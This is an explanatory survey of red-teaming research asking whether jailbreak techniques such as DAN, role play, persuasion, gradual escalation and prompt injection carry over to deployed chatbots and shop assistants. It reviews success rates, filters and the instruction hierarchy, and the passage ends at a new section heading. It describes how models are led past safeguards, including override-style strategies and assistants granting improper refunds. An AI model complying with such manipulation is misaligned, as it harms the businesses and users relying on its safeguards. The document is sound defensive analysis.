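# Do jailbreak and manipulation techniques from red-teaming research work on deployed LLM applications?

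## The techniques, and what a deployed application adds to a model

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. The companies that make the best-known models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (the providers), train them to be helpful but also to refuse some requests, like those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its provider trained it to refuse. Users began trading jailbreaks soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In a practice called red-teaming, researchers now write jailbreaks to find weaknesses before someone else exploits them.

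Much of this research tests a model on its own, but the public usually uses models through deployed applications, such as a shop's support assistant or a consumer chatbot. An application combines the model with a developer's instructions, a company's data, software tools, filters and monitoring. A technique that works on the model alone may fail on the application or work better there, and the published evidence does not settle how often each happens.

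### Personas, emotions and false contexts

Persona adoption means asking the model to speak as a character free of its rules. The famous case is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a character that users told ChatGPT to play and that supposedly didn't have to obey OpenAI's policies. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, 1,405 of which were jailbreaks. The original DAN text and its close variants stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against them. About 71% of the jailbreaks the researchers tested worked less than a tenth of the time on the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023, though rewording made the strongest ones more effective again. Role play is still widely used as a method, even though the DAN prompt is obsolete.

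*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) used "competing objectives" as an early explanation of why asking a model to play a character can work as a jailbreak. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly and following instructions, but also for refusing harmful requests. A long list of instructions about how to play DAN sets these goals against each other, and the model may comply instead of refusing.

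In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models as they played up to 275 roles. The roles differed most in how far their activity lay from that of the Assistant, the helpful default character that training produces. Pushing the activity away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on other identities, and keeping it within a normal range made them more resistant to persona jailbreaks. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties a model only loosely to its default character.

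Emotional framing presents a request with distress, urgency, flattery or guilt, so that refusal seems unkind. The standard reference, *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024), draws on psychology, marketing and neighbouring fields to sort 40 persuasion techniques under 13 strategies. The list includes emotional appeals, compliments and time pressure, as well as logical argument, false information and the foot-in-the-door approach, in which a small request prepares the model for a larger one. Requests rephrased with these techniques succeeded more than 92% of the time within ten trials on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of which providers have long since replaced.

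Newer models resist persuasion better but are not immune to it. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, ran 126,000 conversations with three smaller models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, asking for help with making regulated drugs. They compared each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone that left out the persuasion. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. More than a third of the control requests succeeded, so a raw success rate would overstate the effect of persuasion. The effect also varied by technique. Flattery raised compliance from 19% to 26%, while first getting the model to grant an easier, related request raised it from 47% to 83%. Meincke and colleagues warn that the wording of each prompt affected the size of the effect, so the results cannot support a general ranking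 of techniques, but they give little support to the idea that a compliment alone is very effective.

Nobody knows for certain why persuasion works on a model, but Meincke and colleagues think the most likely cause is imitation. Human writing is full of people who defer to experts and keep to commitments, and the people who rate a model's answers during training then reward politeness and cooperation. Lu and colleagues found that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users moved models away from the Assistant character, while bounded tasks such as coding or how-to questions kept them in it. A shop assistant spends most of its time on bounded tasks, which should help it stay in character, although distressed customers are not rare in customer service.

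Context manipulation changes what the model treats as true about the conversation. A user may state a false premise, such as that the model has already granted the same request. An attacker may also forge a message from the developer or plant text in a page the model will read later. Gradual escalation is another form of context manipulation. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes a version that starts with an innocuous question and escalates in small steps, building on the model's earlier replies. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) suggests this may work because no single turn is openly harmful, so the model's internal activity stays in the region associated with harmless requests right up to the last turn. If so, keeping conversation history is part of the weakness. *Building Safe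 GenAI Applications* (2025) also lists systems that keep no history as more resistant.

These families overlap. Starting with a small request, for example, is on Zeng and colleagues' list of persuasion techniques, but it is also a form of gradual escalation. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) divides jailbreak techniques into seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and false claims of special privileges, and labels its 1,364 attack conversations to capture combinations of techniques. It also covers methods outside the three families here, such as disguising a request with odd spelling or encoding.

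### Defying the provider, defying the developer

A customer who talks a shop's assistant into granting a refund that the shop's rules forbid is using prompt injection, an input that makes a model disregard the instructions of the developer who built an application on it. This isn't a jailbreak, because no provider trains its model to refuse refunds. According to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), jailbreaks target the safety behaviour trained into a model, whereas prompt injections target the application built on it. The paper gives the example of a car-sales bot whose user orders it to sell a car for one dollar.

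The injection is direct when the user types it and indirect when it sits in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email. In the indirect case, the user may be the victim. All three families can serve either purpose. For example, a persona can get a model to break its provider's rules, or just get a sales bot to give gardening advice.

Prompt injection is possible because a model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's message and any retrieved pages as the same kind of text. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argued that models often gave all of it equal priority. They proposed the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above retrieved text. They generated examples in which a lower-ranking instruction was either compatible with the higher-ranking ones (a customer asks the sales bot to speak Spanish)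 or conflicted with them, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the compatible instructions and ignore or refuse the conflicting ones. Robustness to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, even though the training examples included no jailbreaks, but the training also led the model to refuse some harmless requests.

OpenAI has since added a rank. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) puts the provider's messages first, then the developer's, the user's and the output of tools. One can picture the rule as starting with every possible reply and removing, rank by rank, those that break an instruction. The model should ignore any instruction that would leave no replies. This ranking depends on the application labelling each piece of text with its true source. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model that has learned to rank by label will also give weight to a false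 label.

How well the training holds varies widely between models. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. The worst configuration followed the higher-ranking instruction in 32.9% of conflicts, and the best in 97.8%. On average, models followed the developer over the user 84.6% of the time, but followed the user over text planted in tool output only 69.6% of the time.

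### One message through a shop assistant

A customer of an online camping shop might write that her tent arrived torn, that the trip was for her father's last birthday, and that she needs her money back today. The return period ended a month ago, and she may or may not be telling the truth.

Her message first reaches an input filter, a separate classifier or model call that can block it. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the technical documentation for the British government's information chatbot, describes a model call that passes or fails each question depending on whether it looks like a jailbreak attempt. Such a filter can stop a DAN prompt, because such prompts contain recognisable malicious content. Russinovich and colleagues note that this makes one-shot jailbreaks easy to block once discovered, and that an attack made up of harmless-looking turns is harder to catch. Her message about the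 tent contains nothing recognisably malicious. It is a complaint, and the filter has to let complaints through for the shop's assistant to be useful.

The application then adds the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. These might limit the assistant to the shop's business, give the return period and tell it to refer disputes to a human colleague. A system prompt can prevent much off-topic conversation, and its wording matters. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling models to disregard attempts to override a rule, average compliance with the rule rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. However, the system prompt is only text, and training determines how closely the model follows it.

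The application next adds retrieved pages, such as the returns policy, the customer's order and perhaps the product description. An order record is a good defence against false premises, since it shows the delivery date whatever the customer claims. Retrieval also creates a risk, because outsiders may have written some of what the application fetches. In one of the test environments McCauley and colleagues built, a simulated retail assistant finds a conflicting instruction inside a product description.

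The model drafts a response from all of this. Its safety training can stop requests for harmful content, and the instruction hierarchy can stop attempts to override the shop's rules. Neither settles how to handle the tent request, because the customer is asking for an exception without telling the model to ignore any instructions. A model that tends to be accommodating could mistake the exception for good service and grant it.

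Granting the refund requires a tool call, a structured request from the model to the shop's refund software. That software can check the delivery date, cap the amount or hold the payment until an employee approves it. Emotional framing doesn't affect the date check, because the code only compares the date with a limit and doesn't process the story about the birthday. If the developer left out these checks and let the software pay whatever the model requests, the model's judgement is the only remaining safeguard.

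An output filter checks the reply before the customer sees it. In GOV.UK Chat, the filter is another model call that compares the answer with a numbered list of rules on matters such as personal data, illegal advice and political rhetoric. A filter can catch replies that the model should have refused to give. On two of ten tasks tested by Russinovich and colleagues, Google's Gemini Pro model complied but the output filter of the public Gemini service was triggered. A filter for harmful content would not catch a polite promise of a refund, so the shop would need its own rule about promises.

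Finally, the application logs the exchange. Staff can use the log to notice the same sad story coming from forty accounts, close those accounts and fix whichever layer failed, but logging cannot stop this conversation from going wrong. Many applications have only some of these layers.

### Success rates and three kinds of transfer

Researchers summarise their tests with the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or automated judge counts as successful. The rate depends on the attackers' goal, the judge's strictness and the number of tries. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer, good or bad, whereas Zeng and colleagues counted only answers with the top score for harm. The number of tries can matter more. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to make OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini break simple rules, such as keeping a password secret. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks but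 on only 1.5% of individual attempts, since they made about 33 attempts per task. Further hierarchy training brought the per-task figure down to 11.7%, and a monitor on the model's output brought it to 7.1%.

Whether a laboratory figure is relevant to the camping shop depends on transfer, which can mean three things. The most studied is transfer from one model to another. Shen and colleagues found that prompts written for ChatGPT also worked on models from other makers. Results in 2026 are more uneven. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) report that attacks found on an open model succeeded between 15% and 90% of the time on five closed models from three companies.

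Transfer from a bare model to an application is different because the attack must also get through the application's other layers. The remaining kind is transfer from research goals to business goals. Jailbreak researchers mostly try to extract harmful text, while a shop worries about improper refunds, invented discounts and leaked customer records. Safety training may do little against a request for a refund, so a model that reliably refuses to produce harmful text could still grant improper refunds. Conversely, strict refund software can block them even when the model is weak. Success at one kind of transfer is therefore poor evidence of success at the others.

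People have drawn three conclusions from the research so far. The first is that the techniques also work on deployed applications, because an application inherits the weaknesses of the model inside it. The second is that published success rates overstate the risk, because they come largely from tests that use bare models, lenient judges and repeated attempts. The third is that customer-service systems do fail, but mostly against techniques other than the personas and emotional appeals that jailbreaks are known for.

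## The case that the techniques carry over to deployed products

One reason to expect these techniques to work on deployed applications is that an application usually runs on a model from one of a few providers, and adding a system prompt, a returns policy and a refund tool doesn't retrain that model. If role play gets the model to write something its provider forbids, it should do the same inside the application unless another layer stops it. The best evidence that these other layers often fail comes from people who typed jailbreaks into products as a customer would.

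Tests of deployed products go back to 2023, when Liu, Deng and colleagues reported in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* that 31 of 36 commercial applications were vulnerable to prompt injection. The result is dated, since providers have replaced the models involved. The attack also did not rely on personas or emotional appeals.

### Seventeen products tested by hand

*Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* is the broadest test of jailbreaks on consumer products, with data as of 10 November 2024. It comes from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42's staff chose 17 text and chatbot products from a list of the 50 most popular generative AI websites and tested each one's default model through its ordinary web page. Web pages are hard to test automatically, so they worked by hand and read the replies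 to decide which attempts had succeeded.

The staff pursued eight goals. Five concerned safety: getting the product to encourage self-harm, write malicious software, produce hateful content, give information on weapons or advise on crime. The other three were getting it to leak the system prompt, the model's training data or personal data.

For each goal they tried six single-turn strategies, in which one message carries the whole attack:

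- DAN
- role play as some other character, such as an unethical scientist
- storytelling, which places the request inside a piece of fiction
- payload smuggling, which hides the request in an encoding or odd formatting
- instruction override, which tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions
- repeated token, which has the model repeat one word until its output breaks down

They also tried two multi-turn strategies. One was the gradual escalation that Russinovich and colleagues described, and the other had the model grade answers for harmfulness and then supply examples for each grade. Each strategy had five prompts, and the staff ran every prompt five times, which gives 25 attempts per strategy for each goal and product, or 3,400 attempts per goal across all strategies and products.

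Every product failed on at least one goal, and most were vulnerable to several strategies. On the safety goals, storytelling succeeded in 52.1% to 73.9% of attempts and role play in 48.5% to 69.9%, depending on the goal. DAN succeeded in only 7.5% to 9.2%. The combined success rate of the multi-turn strategies ranged from 39.5% for criminal activity to 54.6% for malicious software.

Two single-turn strategies, storytelling and role play, did better than either multi-turn strategy, which Unit 42's staff had picked as the most effective they had seen. An attacker with a good story may therefore need only one message. Unit 42 concludes that multi-turn attacks generally work better, since the six single-turn strategies averaged only 20.7% to 28.3%, but that average includes strategies that hardly ever worked on safety goals.

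Leaks were much rarer. Almost no attempts extracted personal data, and 1.6% of single-turn attempts and 0.2% of multi-turn ones extracted the system prompt. Training data leaked in 0.4% of single-turn attempts, all of them on one product. The published rates imply that this product leaked training data in about ten of its 25 repeated-token attempts, so a low average across products can hide a high rate in one of them. These results are also weak evidence about whether a shop's chatbot would leak customer records, because a general chatbot doesn't normally have access to a shop's order database.

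### Why role play works when DAN does not

DAN is itself a persona, so the gap between DAN and role play needs explaining. Unit 42 thinks the likely cause is that providers have trained their models against known attacks. The DAN text circulated so widely that any provider could collect copies and teach a model to refuse them. Role play has no fixed text because each user can invent a new character and scene, and a model that refused them all would be useless to novelists and drama teachers. If this explanation is right, training blocks a known wording, but other jailbreaks of the same kind still work. Shen and colleagues' finding that the strongest old jailbreaks worked again after rewording supports this.

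Another possible explanation is that the DAN prompt openly describes a persona with no rules, which makes it easy to recognize as an attack, whereas a role-play scene supplies a reason for the forbidden content. Unit 42 did not test DAN's idea in new wording, so its results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The same contrast appears in custom GPTs, which are closer to a shop assistant. They are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers set up with their own instructions, files and connections, and publish in OpenAI's GPT Store. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, sent jailbreaks to thousands of them. Role play worked on 96.5% and a DAN-type prompt on 6.0%. But the team used one prompt per technique, and each prompt asked for something different, so the request may account for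 part of the gap. The paper also gives its sample as 14,904 apps, while its counts by category add up to only about 4,650.

Unlike Unit 42's study, this one compares a direct request with a role-play version. The custom GPTs did not comply when the team asked directly for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, but 69.5% complied when the team put the request inside a scene with characters. This is fairly direct evidence that the role play caused them to comply. A request for a fake bank email succeeded on 91.2% of the apps, apparently without any persona. Refusals were already weak in that case, so a jailbreak technique had little to overcome.

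System prompts were also far easier to extract from custom GPTs than from the products Unit 42 tested. Ogundoyin and colleagues found that over 92% of custom GPTs leaked them, and *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) reports a success rate of over 80% on the most popular ones. A plausible reason is that the companies behind the biggest web products protect their instructions, while most people who publish a custom GPT never think to. A small business that sets up its own assistant may be more like the people who publish custom GPTs.

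Personas may also make other techniques stronger. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, put a persona in the system prompt, where customers cannot normally write. They found that it nearly eliminated refusals but added little harmful output until they combined it with another attack.

### How far to trust the Unit 42 result

Palo Alto Networks sells protection against the failures its researchers looked for, and the article advertises that protection. This is a reason to read its findings cautiously, although the article also calls its tests edge cases and describes most AI models as safe when people use them responsibly.

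A bigger problem is that the products are anonymous, so outsiders can't repeat the test on them or check whether providers have fixed them. Outsiders also can't tell how many different models the 17 websites used. If ten of the sites used the same model, their failures would largely be repeated observations of the same failure.

The strategies listed include no plain request, so the study cannot show how much role play added. Plain requests can succeed often enough to matter, as Meincke and colleagues' control prompts showed. The DAN results help a little, because products that rejected more than 90% of DAN attempts at the same goals were clearly capable of refusing them. But DAN's notoriety may have triggered some of those refusals, in which case plain requests would have done better than DAN did.

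The study also did not test emotional manipulation. One of its charts has a bar labeled "Persuasion and Manipulation", but the bar appears to show the instruction-override results, so the chart is not evidence that emotional manipulation fails on products.

Unit 42's earlier research found that strong content filters cut the success rate of the grading strategy by 89.2 percentage points on average. The strategy still succeeded in 45.9% of attempts at the safety goals, so many of the 17 products probably weren't running filters that strong. This supports the view that the techniques carry over to products as companies had deployed them, but it doesn't show that they would carry over to a carefully protected product. The products were also general chatbots, and the techniques rank differently in tests on customer-service agents.

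Finally, the models are two years old. In Ogundoyin and colleagues' study, the role-play prompt worked on GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.5, but not on any of the four o1 and o3-mini models they tried. Those are OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. One prompt per model is weak evidence, but role play may already have been becoming less effective by early 2025.

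### Product tests from 2026

A newer test covers fewer products and names them. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in May and June 2026. They also tested the first three through the API, which developers use to connect their own software to a model. They used only gradual escalation. In each run, an attacking model tried to elicit one of ten harmful outputs, in English or French, over up to 20 turns. A judge model scored the replies, and a run counted as a success only if at least one reply contained no refusal and scored at least four out of five for both persuasiveness and detail.

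Of 420 runs, 145 (35%) succeeded. Among the consumer apps, the success rate was 67% on Gemini, 38% on ChatGPT, and 5% on Meta AI. On Claude, it was 10% in English and 3% in French. At these rates, about 70 of the 240 runs on consumer apps succeeded.

Unit 42's finding that every product fails somewhere therefore still held in mid-2026, at least for these four apps, but a single figure no longer describes how often products fail. Unit 42 reported that gradual escalation succeeded 43.2% of the time across the products it tested, which is far too low for one of these apps and far too high for two others. The spread may have been just as wide in 2024, but the anonymous results don't show it.

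The low figures also need careful interpretation. Meta AI's classifier blocked 87% of its runs, mostly in response to harmless opening messages. An assistant that cuts off harmless conversations will resist gradual escalation, but it would be impractical for handling a shop's complaints. Claude and Meta AI were also much more vulnerable to one kind of goal than to the rest. Requests for help finding tools to make sexual images of someone without consent succeeded in four of six runs on Claude, two of six on Meta AI and all six on ChatGPT. Steel and colleagues note that each category had very few runs.

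When the team pursued the same goal on the same system up to three times, the verdicts differed in 27% of cases overall and in half of Gemini's cases. Some of this variation comes from the attacking model, which wrote new messages each time. But a customer who tries again is also likely to write new messages, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a product is safe.

Newer models do not reliably fix the problem. When Google released a new version of its Gemini Flash model partway through the study, the team reran the full API test. The overall success rate changed little, from 58% to 62%, but results for some types of attack changed sharply. Self-harm attacks succeeded in four of twelve runs, down from ten, while attacks seeking help with bullying children succeeded in all six runs, up from one. This is roughly what one would expect if providers fix particular failures but the technique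 still works elsewhere.

Steel and colleagues did not test role play or emotional appeals separately, although some of their conversations drifted into fiction. More recent evidence on role play is weak. Telos' *The Oldest Failure Mode in Chatbot Safety Still Isn't Fixed*, a newsletter article, reports a May 2026 test in which a user in a harmful role play begins to show real distress. Only one of the five providers tested had a flagship range that handled this consistently. The test used one type of scenario and ten runs per model, so it suggests that role play still causes problems but does not show how often.

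Product failures can also have little to do with jailbreak technique. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up accounts as 13-year-olds on ten AI platforms and asked for help planning violence. According to Steel and colleagues' summary, eight of the ten regularly assisted. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reported that Google and OpenAI responded by pointing to newer models with better safety features. The result is alarming, but a product that will help a self-declared child plan an attack may not need much manipulation, so the test is better evidence that refusals are weak than that personas are effective.

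### Why PrompTrend's rates are so much lower

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) reports lower success rates than Unit 42 for the same kinds of technique. The researchers collected 198 jailbreaks that people had shared on Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025. They rewrote each one in 71 ways and sent the results to nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Of these attempts, 2.0% succeeded. Emotional manipulation was the most effective rewrite at 4.9%, compared with 3.5% for role play and 2.7% for Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. The paper's discussion attributes the 4.9% to persona and emotional prompts together, but its results table attributes it to emotional manipulation alone.

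Gasmi and colleagues tested the models through APIs, not consumer apps, so product filters cannot explain the low rates. The scoring probably explains much of the difference. The team put 44.9% of replies in a "neutral" category for partial or ambiguous compliance and counted none of them as successes. If a quarter of those replies had contained something an attacker could use, the overall success rate would have been about 13%.

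The choice of prompts also affects the success rates. Unit 42 wrote prompts for strategies that had worked before and reported each strategy separately. PrompTrend applied every rewrite to every prompt, whether or not they suited each other, and averaged the results. Its prompts also came from public forums, which providers can read too. Its 4.9% can therefore be read as an estimate of how often a jailbreak copied from the internet works after a mechanical rewrite, and Unit 42's roughly 60% as an estimate of how often a person with some skill succeeds. A shop will face both kinds of attacker, but probably more who copy jailbreaks from the internet.

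PrompTrend supports the carry-over view on one point, that social techniques work better than technical disguises. Emotional manipulation succeeded 11.2% of the time against Claude 4 Sonnet, the most vulnerable model in the study. But the differences between techniques are small, and padding a prompt with harmless text succeeded in 4.4% of attempts, more often than role play did. This makes the results weak evidence that models have psychological weaknesses. The paper also reports success rates of 11.3% and 16.9% for two groups of prompts in a smaller set of tests, which are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 2.0%.

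### What predicts transfer between models

PrompTrend found that only 16.9% of its rewriting methods succeeded more than 2% of the time across model families. Other researchers have seen jailbreaks transfer easily between models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) offer a possible explanation for both results in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*.

The researchers tested 20 open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge model scored each reply from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a fully harmful and helpful one.

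They defined a prompt's strength as its average score over the ten replies and its success as its highest score. A prompt that gets one perfect harmful answer and nine refusals has a success of 1 but a strength of only 0.1. A prompt with a strength of 0.9 defeats the model's safety training nearly every time.

They measured the similarity of two models with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found its neighbours in each model, the 100 other prompts that the model represents most similarly in its internal activity. The score is the number of prompt-neighbour pairs the models share, divided by the number found in either model. Two models score highly if they group the same requests together, even if one is much larger. Using harmless prompts keeps the score from simply reflecting similar refusal training.

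The team then found that a prompt's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the models were more similar. No highly similar pair showed poor transfer, but some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The pattern was more consistent among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. When the researchers made one model more like another, jailbreaks transferred better between them, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer.

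This explains how transfer can be common in one study and rare in another. A weak prompt that occasionally works on one model will seldom work on a different one, and PrompTrend's rewrites were mostly weak. It is also the best theoretical support for the view that techniques carry over to deployed products. Because an application is so similar to the bare model inside it, a prompt that reliably defeats the model should also defeat the application unless another layer blocks it. Angell and colleagues did not test this, since they used single messages and no deployed products. They conclude that developers should put safeguards outside the model, because training alone leaves the shared weakness in place.

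A product behaves only roughly like its underlying model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their APIs and their chat pages. They tested no jailbreaks, but one of their benchmarks measured how often a model sides with whoever is telling the story, even when the facts are reversed. On that test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 percentage points worse in the chat product than through the API. A customer with a sad story might therefore find the product easier to manipulate than the model alone.

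## The case that published success rates overstate the risk

In most jailbreak papers, researchers send a prompt to a model and have a judge score the reply. In a deployed application, input and output filters can also block the attack. In *SoK*, a survey of such filters, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) therefore count a jailbreak as successful only if it gets past both the model's own training and the filter. By that standard, most published success rates cover only part of what an attacker has to do.

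In a hypothetical example, a role-play prompt succeeds against an unfiltered model 60% of the time, an input filter catches 80% of such prompts, and an output filter catches 80% of the harmful replies. If the filters' errors are independent, the prompt succeeds against the application 2.4% of the time, and a paper that tested only the model would report a rate 25 times too high. The argument holds as long as deployed applications have filters and those filters catch a good share of attacks. Unit 42's results on 17 products suggest that in 2024 many applications had weak filters or none. The evidence is stronger for the second condition, that filters catch attacks when developers install them.

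### Ten attacks and six filters

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested published attacks against models with both input and output filters. They used 417 harmful requests from existing benchmarks on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and five small open models, all of which are now old.

Some of the ten attacks used a second model to rewrite a request until the target complied. Others searched automatically for effective wording, split the request into innocent-looking pieces, or disguised it as a programming task. One was the gradual escalation that Russinovich and colleagues described, and another placed the request inside several layers of fiction. None relied on emotional framing.

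Four of the six filters were classifiers: OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, and InjecGuard, which other researchers built to detect prompt injection. The fifth, GradSafe, checks only the input. It looks for patterns in how a model's parameters would have to change for it to comply with the prompt. The sixth was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which the team asked whether a text described harmful behaviour.

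For each combination, Xin and colleagues reported how often the attack worked on the bare model and how often an attempt passed both checks unflagged. These are some of their results for GPT-4o:

| Attack | Success on the bare model | Passed OpenAI's moderation service | Passed Llama Guard | Passed o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a second model | 54% | 50% | 48% | 4% |
| Splitting into pieces | 36% | 50% | 17% | 3% |
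| Programming disguise | 71% | 41% | 13% | 2% |
| Layered fiction | 5% | 26% | 13% | 0% |
| Gradual escalation | 43% | 23% | 4% | 1% |

On the two commercial models, no attack got more than 6% of its attempts past o3. Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every technique and that earlier papers may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

An attempt can pass the filters and still fail because the model refuses it. The tables don't report how often attempts both passed the filters and got past the model's refusals, but that rate can be bounded from the separate figures. On GPT-4o, the programming disguise succeeded in somewhere between 12% and 41% of attempts with OpenAI's moderation service in place, and in at most 2% with o3 in place.

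The same attack shows why one can't simply multiply the filters' error rates together. The moderation service flagged 10% of the disguised inputs and 59% of the outputs, and 41% of attempts passed both checks. The output check alone would also have let 41% through, so the input check blocked no additional attempts.

Llama Guard flagged 95% of gradual escalation attacks at the input stage, although Russinovich and colleagues expected such attacks to be hard to catch. Xin and colleagues explain that the harm is still detectable in the final conversation. A filter that checks each message on its own might catch fewer of these attacks, and one that reacts only at the end may be too late to stop the earlier replies.

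The result for layered fiction is harder to interpret. Without a filter, this attack worked only 5% of the time on GPT-4o and 6% on GPT-4 Turbo, while Unit 42's storytelling prompts worked on web products more than half the time in late 2024. The most likely reason is that Xin and colleagues used a template published in 2023, and Unit 42's staff wrote their own stories. The results for DAN and role play differed in much the same way. A filter's record against a well-known template is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a new story.

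A few of the published figures can't be right. In one row, Prompt Guard flags 99% of the inputs yet passes 29% of the attempts. The claim about "at least one filter" also depends on hindsight, because a developer has to choose a filter before knowing which attack is coming. This objection largely doesn't apply to o3, which did well against every attack but has other drawbacks.

### What filters cost ordinary users

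Prompt Guard caught almost every attack in this study. It also flagged every harmless prompt, which makes its detection rate worthless. Xin and colleagues discovered this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a history of bomb technology alongside a request for bomb-making instructions. They then ran both sets through the filters without any jailbreak:

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
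|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% |

Even a small false-alarm rate matters when nearly all users are honest. If 200 of a shop's 10,000 messages are attacks, a filter with o3's false-alarm rate would block about 1,370 ordinary messages to stop those 200. With Llama Guard's rate, it would block about 590. The real numbers should be lower, because most customers ask about harmless-looking things such as delivery dates. But even at a 1% rate, the filter would block 98 ordinary messages. A camping shop sells gas canisters, knives and firelighters, so its customers will ask more questions that look dangerous out of context than a bookshop's customers would.

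The o3 filter, the strongest in the study, also added about seven seconds and one cent to each exchange, compared with 0.03 seconds for Llama Guard. A company might accept that for a few sensitive conversations, but many shops wouldn't want to run the filter on every message and make customers wait that long to find out where a parcel is. They could run Llama Guard on every message, but it let through nearly half the attempts in one of the attacks on GPT-4o.

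### Famous prompts and natural ones

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on personas that published success rates overstate the risk, but it also raises a serious problem for that view. The researchers tried 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 questions that break providers' usage policies. They then added eight defences, including several classifiers, a test for improbable text and a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly.

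Three of the attacks were the most popular prompts on a jailbreak-sharing website. The most effective, which has the model speak as an amoral adviser, succeeded 62% of the time on average without the added defences. The other two succeeded 43% of the time. All eight defences together cut the success rates of all three to zero, as did Prompt Guard alone.

Chu and colleagues attribute this to the prompts' similarity to one another. The success rates of attacks that automatically modify such prompts also fell to zero, even for the attack that had worked best on the bare models, at 87%. Copied jailbreaks are also conspicuously long. The three from the website averaged more than 670 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while the forbidden questions averaged about 15.

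Two methods that write more natural prompts held up better. In both, a second model drafts a prompt, receives feedback on the target's reply and revises the draft. Their success rates fell from 64% to 16% and from 65% to 19%. The paper singles out these two, but two other methods also had success rates above 15%. Splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces still worked 36% of the time, and a method that needs access to the model's internals worked 17% of the time. A customer wouldn't have that access but could rephrase a request after a refusal.

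These rates are per question, not per message, and the attacker could revise each prompt up to 50 times. They also include some questions that hardly needed a jailbreak. Without one, forbidden questions got an answer 42% of the time overall, but 3% of the time for illegal activities and 94% for requests to conceal the use of AI. In six of the 16 categories, plain questions succeeded at least 78% of the time. The results with defenses aren't broken down by category, so some of the 16% that still succeeded may be answers that the model and filters had little reason to block.

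On Llama 3.1, plain questions succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an average of 26% for jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to refuse the jailbreak wording. This fits the suspicion that DAN's notoriety caused some of the refusals in Unit 42's tests. As with Meincke and colleagues' control prompts, the raw success rate overstates what the jailbreak adds, even without a filter.

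The two studies disagree about Prompt Guard. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu and colleagues found that it only reduced the success rate of one prompt-revising method from 65% to 59%. Xin and colleagues found that it flagged at least 94% of the inputs from the same method. The results probably differ because Xin and colleagues added the filter's "jailbreak" and "injection" scores together, which would also help explain why it flagged every harmless prompt. A developer could get either result from the same filter, depending on the settings. Chu and colleagues measured only how well the defences stopped attacks, so their work can't show how many honest users all eight together would have turned away.

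Success rates also go out of date. Chu and colleagues repeated their attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks for seven months in 2024. After a February update to GPT-3.5, nearly every attack on it became less effective, and the prompts copied from the website largely stopped working. Results on GPT-4 changed little. A published rate may no longer apply a year after the experiments, though a shop can't assume that it has fallen.

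### A chatbot with real users

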